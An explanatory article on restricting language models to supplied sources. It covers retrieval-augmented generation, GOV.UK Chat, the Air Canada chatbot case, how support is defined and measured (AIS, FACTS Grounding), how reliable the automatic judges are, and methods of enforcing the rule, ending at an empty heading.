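# Restricting a language model to its sources: what the rule prevents and what it costs

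## What the restriction is and why developers impose it

A language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing during training. Source restriction, which some developers call strict grounding, is the rule that the model may assert only what a supplied or approved set of documents supports. This is stricter than advising the model to consult the documents first, because the rule applies even when the model could have answered correctly without them.

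The rule is common. In May 2026, the UK government opened an assistant called GOV.UK Chat to users of its app. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) presents the assistant's answers as grounded in official government information. According to the public guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the tool uses only GOV.UK guidance to answer questions. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, lists "external knowledge restriction" among its techniques for reducing hallucination, in which a model confidently states things it has made up. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) is a standard test of the rule, and each of its 1,719 items pairs a document with an instruction to rely only on that document.

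### How the documents reach the model

The documents usually arrive through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. RAG is now the default way to give a model knowledge it did not get from training, according to the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

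DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK technology department's official record of the system, published in October 2025, describes the steps. Before anyone asks a question, software splits about 100,000 web pages into roughly 700,000 short chunks, following the headings on each page. A second, smaller model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software stores these lists in a search index. When a user types a question, the smaller model converts it in the same way, and the software finds the chunks whose numbers are closest. It puts those chunks in the prompt, the text that the language model receives, together with the question and the developers' instructions. The language model writes an answer, a further check screens it, and the user sees it with links to the source pages.

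In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, as Tang and colleagues describe. Source restriction is a separate choice about what the model may assert once the search is over, whether or not the model directed it.

### The model's own knowledge and the supplied text

A language model can answer some questions without being given a document. Research papers call the knowledge it uses parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge stops growing when training ends. A person can read, correct or delete the text supplied to a model, but nobody can look through the parameters and find the sentence behind an answer.

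A model uses both its parameters and the supplied sources in every answer, and the parameters can't be turned off. According to DSIT, the developers of GOV.UK Chat instruct the model to ignore its training data, but a model that did so literally could not read English. The rule can sensibly apply only to the claims in the answer. Even that limit is slightly blurred, because a model sometimes needs background knowledge to connect two passages or draw an inference from them, as OpenAI's *Model guidance* tells developers.

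Answering from memory and staying within a supplied document are also different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on factual questions from memory and 36.2% on staying within a document, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1% on the same tests.

Many question-answering systems before RAG were extractive, meaning that they copied a span of text from a document and could not answer from anything else. RAG began without this restriction. Lewis and colleagues let the model write freely, and they counted it as an advantage that, on one standard test, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A developer who now tells a RAG system to stay within its documents is using an instruction to restore a limit that was built into extractive systems.

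### Strict and permissive prompts

Developers usually impose the restriction with a sentence or two in the prompt. A strict prompt tells the model to answer only from the documents, while a permissive one also lets it use its own knowledge. OpenAI offers a version of each to developers using its older GPT-4.1 model. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) describes the strict form as common in research and in working systems, and prints the pair of prompts used in a set of experiments.

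| | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query." Failing that, the model must reply that it lacks the information, even if the user insists. | The model starts from the supplied text, but if it needs other basic knowledge and is confident, "you can use some of your own knowledge to help answer the question". |
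| Canedo | "Answer the question using only the provided facts" | "Use the provided information along with your own knowledge to answer the question." |

The prompts' wordings differ in ways that matter when comparing experiments. OpenAI's strict prompt lets the model decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer, while Canedo's doesn't cover that case. OpenAI's permissive prompt puts the documents first and lets the model draw on its memory only if it is confident, whereas Canedo's gives documents and memory equal weight. Other policies fall between strict and permissive. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, GOV.UK Chat gives a partial one that points to the nearest guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

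### A benefits office and four kinds of claim

Consider an invented benefits office whose assistant may answer only from the office's approved guidance pages. Most of the pages are sound, but the collection has three ordinary defects:

- The page on the weekly allowance gives £84, which was last year's rate. This year the office pays £88.
- The application form asks for a certified copy of a birth certificate, and no page explains what that is. The model could explain it from training: a photocopy that a solicitor or similar professional has signed to confirm that it matches the original.
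- Two pages give different deadlines for asking the office to review a decision, 21 days on one and 30 days on the other.

A claim the assistant makes is supported if, roughly, a reader of the page would agree that the claim holds according to the page. Supported and unsupported claims can each be true or false, which gives four cases.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Bring proof of address to your interview." A current page lists this requirement. | "The weekly allowance is £84." The page is a year old. |
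| **Unsupported** | "A certified copy is a photocopy that a professional has signed." This is correct, but no page covers it. | "The office opens on Saturday mornings." The model made this up. |

Developers impose the restriction to prevent claims like the one about Saturday opening. A model that obeys it perfectly will also stop explaining certified copies, because the sources don't support that explanation either, and it will keep quoting £84. The rule also gives no way to choose between the conflicting deadlines, since a source page states each one and at most one is right.

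Researchers disagree about whether it matters if a model leaves out claims that are true but unsupported by its sources. The question first arose over automatic summaries. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of what summarising systems add to their sources is true and can give readers useful background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) also defends such additions if they improve the summary and agree with the document and with background knowledge. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which concerns a question-answering system for specialist Greek texts, argues instead that a model that recites a fact from memory when it should have read it in a source commits "the failure a retrieval system exists to prevent".

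Much of this disagreement depends on who can check the model's additions. A researcher with a reference work can separate the true ones from the false, but to the claimant at the benefits office, the explanation of certified copies and the news about Saturday opening look equally authoritative. Without some outside check, a developer who wants to prevent the false addition has to give up the true one as well.

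Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, also sorts claims by source and correctness, but his category of false claims drawn from the supplied text includes the model's misreadings of that text. In the table above, a misreading is unsupported, because nobody who read the document would agree that it makes the claim. A claim is supported and false only when the document itself is wrong.

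Suppose that, on questions the documents do not cover, the model would answer correctly with probability *p*, and that a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a refusal counts as zero, the restriction is worthwhile when *c*(1 − *p*) > *p*, or *c* > *p*/(1 − *p*). For the office's opening hours, *p* is close to zero, so almost any value of *c* justifies the rule. For a general question that the model gets right nine times in ten, a wrong answer has to be more than nine times as harmful as a right one is useful. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for the rule, because a refusal is rarely harmless. A claimant who asks about certified copies and gets no answer still needs to know what one is.

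### Why developers accept the trade

One reason is that people can check the answers. A claimant who reads that the allowance is £84 can follow the link and see whether the page gives that figure. A model that answers from its own knowledge cannot point to the passage behind its answer, even when the answer is correct, as Tang and colleagues note. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists checkable sources among the things RAG adds to a plain chat tool. Operators can check answers too. The Government Digital Service scores its assistant on "groundedness", meaning whether responses strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content, and an evaluator can judge that using only the answer and the page. A permissive prompt makes checking less useful, because the linked page then supports only part of what the user reads. Even under a strict prompt,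 checking against the page exposes the invented Saturday opening but not the outdated £84, because the page gives the same figure.

Developers can also change the documents without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Without further training, they gave the same system a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other and asked who held each post. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. At GOV.UK, the publishing system sends a fresh version of a page to the search index each time an editor publishes or updates it, according to DSIT. An archived government page about the project, also titled *GOV.UK Chat*, gives these frequent updates as the reason for preferring RAG to further training.

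Lewis and colleagues also found that the system got only 4% of the 2018 leaders right when it had the 2016 copy. A system that follows its documents closely enough to benefit from an update will also follow them when they are out of date.

Other facts appear in no training set. Tang and colleagues give a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples, and the benefits office's review deadline is another. This is a reason to supply documents, but it does not by itself justify forbidding everything else. The same is true of much of the argument from updating, although a ban does keep a stale figure from training out of the answer when the page has the new one. The ban matters when the search misses the right page, because the model then has no local information to draw on and may make up something plausible. Its unaided answers to such questions are worth very little,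 so the office loses almost nothing by prohibiting them.

The last reason is that the organisation has to answer for what its assistant tells people. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement fares, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, applied within the week, and was eventually refused. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

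Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case is limited evidence about language models because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The reply may have come from a language model, or an employee may have typed it in years before. The decision is still relevant to how useful the restriction is to an operator. Judged against the airline's bereavement page, the reply was unsupported and false, which is the sort of claim the rule is meant to prevent. The reply linked to the correct page, but this did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have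 to check one part of a website against another. An operator therefore has little reason to expect that links will shift the burden of checking onto users.

The same reasoning also holds an operator responsible when its documents are wrong. Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, and on that view the benefits office would be responsible for the £84 either way. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service warns departments that GOV.UK Chat "can only be as good as the content published on GOV ...". Where guidance runs out, it says it prefers a partial answer, or none, to misleading information, which amounts to giving *c* a high value.

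## How support by a source is defined and measured

Source restriction is only as clear as the word "supports", and researchers did not at first agree on its meaning. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that papers on automatic summaries used "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" for overlapping ideas. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one test for summaries, question answering and descriptions of tables. They call a statement that passes it "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. The rough definition given earlier for the benefits office is a shortened version of theirs.

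### The "according to" test

The definition begins with a simple case, the standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the reader needs only the date. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because the reader can't tell which point in his life the speaker means.

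A standalone proposition is attributable to a passage if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to this passage, ..." with the proposition filled in. The generic hearer is an idealised reader with no special knowledge of the speaker. This reader must affirm the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", and whoever applies the definition sets that level.

Most sentences in a conversation depend on what came before them. Rashkin and colleagues therefore replace each sentence with a paraphrase that has the same meaning but makes sense without the conversation. Linguists call this paraphrase an explicature. Suppose a claimant asks the benefits office's assistant how much the weekly allowance is, and it replies "It's £84", with a link to the allowance page. The full definition has four conditions:

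1. The system must identify a source. The link does this.
2. The sentence must be interpretable in its context. The claimant's question makes clear that "it" is the weekly allowance.
3. The paraphrase must be a standalone proposition. "The office's weekly allowance is £84" is one, once the reader knows the date of the conversation.
4. The generic hearer must affirm "According to the allowance page, the office's weekly allowance is £84", read as a claim about that date.

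If the page gives the figure without a date, the reader will agree that it supports the answer, even though the allowance is now £88. If the page is headed with last year's dates, a careful reader will disagree, because the page then gives only last year's rate. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the page is accurate. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as something to measure separately, and they assume that a system can select its sources for trustworthiness.

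To test the definition, nine trained, full-time annotators in Hyderabad judged responses, with five judging each one. They first read the response without the source and decided whether they could understand it, because readers who have the source tend to use it to fill gaps. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the response. A single unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context was enough to fail the whole response.

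The researchers also withheld the document from some of the question-answering models. Annotators still judged 22% to 25% of those models' intelligible answers attributable, compared with 87% to 88% for similar models that were given the document. An answer can therefore be attributable even when the model was not given the passage that supports it. Citation faithfulness is the separate question of whether the model used the passage.

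Quoting is the safest way to satisfy a strict definition of support. A program that copied sentences from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles passed the test 99% of the time, while journalists' bullet-point summaries of those articles passed 54% of the time.

### Inferences near the line

Assistants are useful partly because they do more than quote. In each example below, again from the invented office, the reader has to supply something the page doesn't state before agreeing with the answer.

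| | On the office's pages | In the answer | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Claimants must provide proof of address." | "You'll need to show where you live." | Very little |
| Arithmetic | "The weekly allowance is £84." | "That comes to £336 every four weeks." | A multiplication, and the assumption that the office makes no deductions |
| Two passages | One page excludes full-time students. Another counts student nurses as full-time students. | "Student nurses can't claim." | The assumption that both pages use "full-time student" in the same sense |
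| Background knowledge | "Send a certified copy of your birth certificate." | "A solicitor can certify the copy." | Knowledge of who certifies documents |

Rashkin and colleagues allow some arithmetic and some reasoning across passages, but they admit that such cases are hard to judge. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a response puts the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the response, a reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

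Paraphrase can also make support hard to judge. Asked about a charity that John Mayer works for, one model gave his full name, but the matching sentence on the source page calls the charity's founder just "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but two of the researchers, judging the same item as experts, did not. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that such differences in naming can leave some doubt about whether the page describes the same person. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on support 88% to 92% of the time. Annotators agreed with the experts 86% of the time on a sample of 50 summaries and 78% of the time on a sample of 50 answers to questions. When the two groups disagreed, the experts tended to be stricter.

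A stricter reader will reject more false inferences, but also more true ones. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the FACTS Grounding test, gives figures for this trade-off. It used language models to judge whether a document supported a response, and compared their verdicts with human labels. Two of the prompts differ mainly in a paragraph that tells the judge to be very strict and to use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". With that paragraph, GPT-4o approved 32% of unsupported responses instead of 53%, and rejected 17% of supported responses instead of 12%. The rates for the other two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, differed in the same directions.

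How strictly the office should judge support depends on the inference. A wrong four-weekly total could lead a claimant to miss a rent payment, so there is some reason to be strict about arithmetic, but refusing to accept "show where you live" as a paraphrase of "proof of address" would not protect anyone.

### How many unsupported statements are true

The harm done by a strict definition of support depends on how much of the text it excludes is correct. Researchers have counted how much of this text is correct in some machine-written summaries, although the models they studied are now old.

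*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* divided unsupported text by where its material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document. For example, one system summarised an article about candidates for mayor of London and called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned Khan and the office, but did not report that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document. If the benefits assistant told a claimant to request a review within 84 days because it took the wrong number from another page, the error would be intrinsic. The invented Saturday opening is extrinsic, and so is the correct explanation of certified copies, because the term covers true additions as well as false ones. All three fail under AIS, which does not distinguish between the two types.

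Annotators for that study read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 17% and 20% of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, and between 63% and 72% an extrinsic one. For the BBC journalists' own summaries, the figures were 7% and 73%. The second figure is high largely because each of these summaries was the article's introductory sentence, which the dataset separates from the rest, and it often contains facts that the remaining text doesn't repeat. Systems trained on such examples learned to add information that wasn't in the text they were summarizing.

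The study found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, meaning added material that isn't in the source, were wrong. Cao and colleagues reached a very different result using articles from the same BBC collection. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries by a model called BART.

| Detail in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
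| Added from outside, true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added from outside, false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 details that BART added from outside its sources, 51% were true. That share may be slightly higher, since Cao and colleagues counted a detail as false when they found nothing online to confirm or refute it.

Part of the gap between the studies comes from what they counted. The earlier study judged whole summaries and counted one as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, so a single wrong name could keep a summary from counting as true even if it contained several correct additions. The models also differed, and models with more knowledge add more true material. Among the summaries with unsupported material in the earlier study, the share that were true ranged from about 3% for a system trained only to summarise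 to about 11% for one first trained on a large body of general text. Neither study can give a current model's value of *p*, the chance in the earlier calculation that an answer from outside the documents is right.

Cao and colleagues also tried to separate the true additions from the false ones automatically. They compared the probability a model assigned to a detail with and without the article, reasoning that the article should make a correct detail more likely but have little effect on an error. A classifier that used these two probabilities, along with whether the detail appears in the article, judged truth correctly 91% of the time. Accepting every detail would have been correct about 85% of the time, because most of the details were true. The result still suggests that a developer could recover some of the true additions without looking each one up.

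Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, took summaries written by journalists to be true and checked whether the places, people and organisations in them appeared in the articles. In the BBC collection, 59.9% of the places in the summaries were missing from the articles. For example, one summary puts a factory fire in Cambridgeshire, but the article mentions the village of Wimblington and not the county.

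Many of these additions are closely linked to things the article names. Dong and colleagues looked up everything named in each article in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found 31.6% of the missing places one link away. Following a second and third link found almost no more of them. If the developer had approved Wikidata as a source, "Cambridgeshire" would have been a supported claim. How much source restriction forbids therefore depends on the collection as well as on how strict the reader is, and a developer can sometimes recover a true addition by approving another source. Approving another source also means more text to search. Following one link from an article's contents brought in 790 facts about places on average, and following two brought in 5,365.

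### How FACTS Grounding scores a response

A measure of support has a loophole because a response with almost no content contains almost nothing unsupported. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the annual report but useless. FACTS Grounding, the test introduced earlier, closes this loophole by scoring each response in two phases.

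In the first phase, judge models decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and disqualify it if it does not. In the second, each judge decides whether the response is grounded, meaning that the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges, with disqualified responses counted as failures. Google DeepMind's (2024) diagram shows the phases in this order, while Cheng and colleagues describe the grounding check first. The order doesn't affect the score, because a response has to pass both.

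The original version disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The test measures a narrow ability. Every request can be answered from its document, so each item has what researchers call sufficient context, and the test doesn't show what a model does when the document lacks the answer. The test also excludes requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, which removes many of the borderline inferences described above. The score doesn't depend on whether the response is true. Jacovi and colleagues specify that a model must not bring in outside knowledge even where that knowledge conflicts with the document, so an assistant that corrected £84 to £88 from memory would fail.

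Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 in December 2025 as part of a suite of four tests. Version 2 uses the same requests and documents as the original, with new judges. In the suite's closed-book test, mentioned earlier, models answer factual questions from memory. Cheng and colleagues give these results for 15 models, in per cent. The last column is the share of closed-book questions each model did not attempt.

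| Model | Grounding | Closed-book | Not attempted, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 45.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
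| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 14.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 10.5 |

The two scores in a row do not show which task a model is better at, because the closed-book questions are unusually hard. Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five other models had all got wrong. Comparing how the models rank in each column is more useful, and the two rankings have little in common. The correlation between the columns is about 0.33, which with 15 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Gemini 3 Pro at staying within a document but answers less than half as many closed-book questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answers more of them correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scores lower at staying within a document. A developer choosing a model for a restricted assistant therefore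 can't infer much about how well it will stay within its sources from its closed-book score or how new it is.

Some closed-book scores are also low more because the model declined to answer than because it lacked the knowledge. GPT-5 mini left two-thirds of the questions unattempted and answered about half of the rest correctly.

By March 2026 the leading scores had risen slightly. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), reported that GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on the closed-book test with 78.93%. These figures are not comparable with the original results from 2024, when the top grounding score was 83.6%, because the judges have changed. Other researchers also use their own judges. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning, describes a set-up with the 860 public items and three judges, none of them from the official version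 2 pair.

### How reliable the automatic judges are

People are too slow to check every response, so almost all large tests of support use software. The early methods were poor. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* compared several of them with people's judgments of whether a summary was faithful. ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, had a correlation of at most 0.20 with those judgments. The best method, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43.

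Language models now do this work, and they make many mistakes. For the original FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on each of three judge models and kept the best prompt for each. Even with those prompts, the judges approved between 32% and 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded, and rejected between 5% and 17% of the grounded ones. The judges used to detect evasive replies did even worse. They matched human labels on 67% to 70% of 450 responses, and the published error rates imply that a judge that always gave the same verdict could have matched 67%.

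Version 2 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had labelled. The rates they report correspond to the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses approved | Grounded responses rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |

Approving all 320 responses would have been 79% accurate, which is better than either judge. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by a different measure, macro-F1, which weights grounded and ungrounded responses equally. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100 on it, while approving everything would have scored 44. The judges can partly distinguish grounded from ungrounded responses, but one judge's verdict is weak evidence about any single answer.

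Judges may also give their own outputs higher scores. In the original test, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are both judges and competitors in version 2. They hold second and third place, but both are less than one percentage point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in fourth, so the order of those three means very little.

The judges' errors also limit how high a score can go. If they made mistakes at the same rates on every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. The rates must vary somewhat, since o3 and o4 mini both scored below 42%, although disqualified responses could explain some of the shortfall. Even so, the 76.17% reported for GPT-5.2 is close to 78%. Much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score may come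 from the judges' mistakes, and further improvement will be hard to measure until the judges improve.

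## How the restriction is enforced and how far models obey it

A developer can enforce source restriction in the prompt, in the model's training, while the model picks each word, or by checking the finished answer. Most developers start with the prompt because it takes almost no work. The other methods exist because models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when they have a document to work from.

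### An instruction in the prompt

A strict prompt changes only the model's input. Like any prompt, it makes some answers more likely and others less, but it cannot prevent the model from answering from memory.

An instruction in the prompt can still have a very large effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) paired 100 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with one-sentence documents that gave a wrong answer. When the prompt told the models to answer "Based ONLY on" the document, all five gave its wrong answer 100% of the time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and not the document, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. These percentages appear to leave out responses that gave neither answer. In a separate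 breakdown that seems to include them, the rate under the "Based ONLY on" prompt was 91% or more.

The documents in that test always contained an answer. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tested questions that the passage didn't answer, using a prompt that included the words "Using only the references above". One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China (1 January 1979), but the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. Three models still answered between 34% and 36% of such questions correctly. Over 99% of the passages did not contain the correct answer, so nearly all of these correct answers must have come from the models' own knowledge. The prompt was partly to blame, because it asked for a bare fact and, like Canedo's strict prompt, offered no way to decline.

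### Training the model to follow its documents

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters. The developer supplies questions, documents and answers that agree with the documents, and the model becomes more likely to follow the documents it receives later. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested one version of fine-tuning alongside six other techniques for controlling how models use supplied text. The training examples included relevant, irrelevant and contradictory documents, and some had no document.

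Fine-tuning and a better prompt each made models that had resisted the document follow it almost perfectly when it was an artificial one-sentence contradiction, such as a statement that Barack Obama was born in France. Neither helped as much on Wikipedia passages or on claims and evidence from the web. A fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters followed relevant Wikipedia passages most often, at 74% of the time.

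Hagström and colleagues also found that, on these more realistic tasks, the average net benefit of each technique was close to zero. This is weaker evidence about source restriction than it seems, because when a document was irrelevant, their benchmark rewarded the model for repeating the answer it would have given without one. A restricted model should withhold that answer.

A more radical approach keeps the knowledge out of the model. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. They trained small models from scratch on this text and matching models on the original. When a model trained on the masked text is used, software masks the names in the question and documents and restores them in the answer. These models could answer almost nothing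 from memory. With passages from a Wikipedia search, one with 1.7 billion parameters answered 44.9% of a standard set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for its counterpart trained on the original text.

The largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works in a model the size of a commercial assistant. Masking names removes only facts about named things, so a model trained this way could still have learned what a certified copy is and explain it without support from the benefits office's pages.

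### Decoding that favours the supplied text

A language model gives every word it could write next a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Decoding is the step that picks a word from them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which computes the scores twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

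P(*y*) = softmax[(1 + *α*) · logit(*y* | *d*, *x*) − *α* · logit(*y* | *x*)]

Here *y* is a possible next word, *d* is the document, and *x* is the question plus the answer so far. The number *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the formula is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the document contradicted the model's own knowledge. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each word's probability given the document by (probability given the document ÷ probability without it)^*α*, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

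Suppose the benefits assistant has written "The weekly allowance is eighty-" and the next word can only be "four" or "eight". The outdated page gives £84, but the model learned this year's figure, £88, in training. With *α* = 1, the calculation might look like this.

| | "four" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the page | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability with the page | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row squared, divided by the first | 1.80 | 0.20 |
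| Probability after rescaling | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The page raised the odds of "four" sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. Context-aware decoding applies the same increase again, which raises the odds to 9:1, or 90%, and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The formula doesn't take into account which figure is true. If the page gave the current rate as "eight" and the model had learned last year's rate of "four", the same calculation would give the correct "eight" a probability of 90%.

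The method's best results came from a test on Wikipedia passages in which the original answer had been replaced with a random one, and the replacement counted as correct. LLaMA 30B gave the replacement 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. On the original passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. The accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained on those questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

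Context-aware decoding favours whatever the document makes more likely, even when the document doesn't support it. When Tao and Agrawal's passages lacked the answer, Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.4% of the time with no passage, 36.2% with the passage, and 11.4% with the passage and context-aware decoding. A stray date in the passage slightly raised the probability of a wrong answer, and context-aware decoding raised it further.

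The adjustment can even make a model miss a correct answer that the document gives. Tao and Agrawal asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a document naming Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the first actor. This can happen when the model was already sure of the answer without the document. If a word has a probability of 95% without the document and 80% with it, the formula with *α* = 1 cuts it to 46%.

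Tao and Agrawal's remedy keeps the word the model would have chosen without the document when the document barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same passages to 66%, but it did so by letting the model use its own knowledge, which the restriction is supposed to prevent. All these methods also need the model's scores for individual words. Tao and Agrawal could not run them on two GPT-5 models because OpenAI's interface did not expose those scores.

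### Deleting unsupported sentences

The last method edits the model's answer without changing the model. A second program checks each sentence of the draft against the passages and deletes any it finds unsupported. This works with any model, but its accuracy is limited by that of the second program.

The error rates given earlier for the two FACTS Grounding judges suggest how this might turn out. Suppose that 10 of every 100 draft sentences are unsupported. At GPT-5's rates, the checker would delete about 7 of those 10, along with 25 of the 90 supported ones. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, it would delete about 5 unsupported sentences and 15 supported ones. The unsupported share of the remaining text would fall from 10% to about 5% or 6%, but the checker would delete at least three supported sentences for each unsupported one. Those rates were measured on whole responses, and a checker may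 do better on single sentences. Deletion can also create errors. If the draft says that claimants can apply online and then that students cannot, deleting the second sentence leaves a supported statement that misleads students.

A language model used as the checker also has its own knowledge. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models judged claims from three collections better than chance without seeing any evidence. Such a checker could pass the explanation of certified copies because the explanation is true, even though no page supports it.

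Smaller, specialised checkers have different weaknesses. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. They edited retrieved passages so that any answer from memory would contradict them, and the classifier did no better than chance at telling those answers from ones that followed the passages. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because the editing had removed the remembered value from every passage, leaving a contradiction to detect. The result is therefore better evidence of a weak checker than of a limit on all checking.

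### How the document and memory compete

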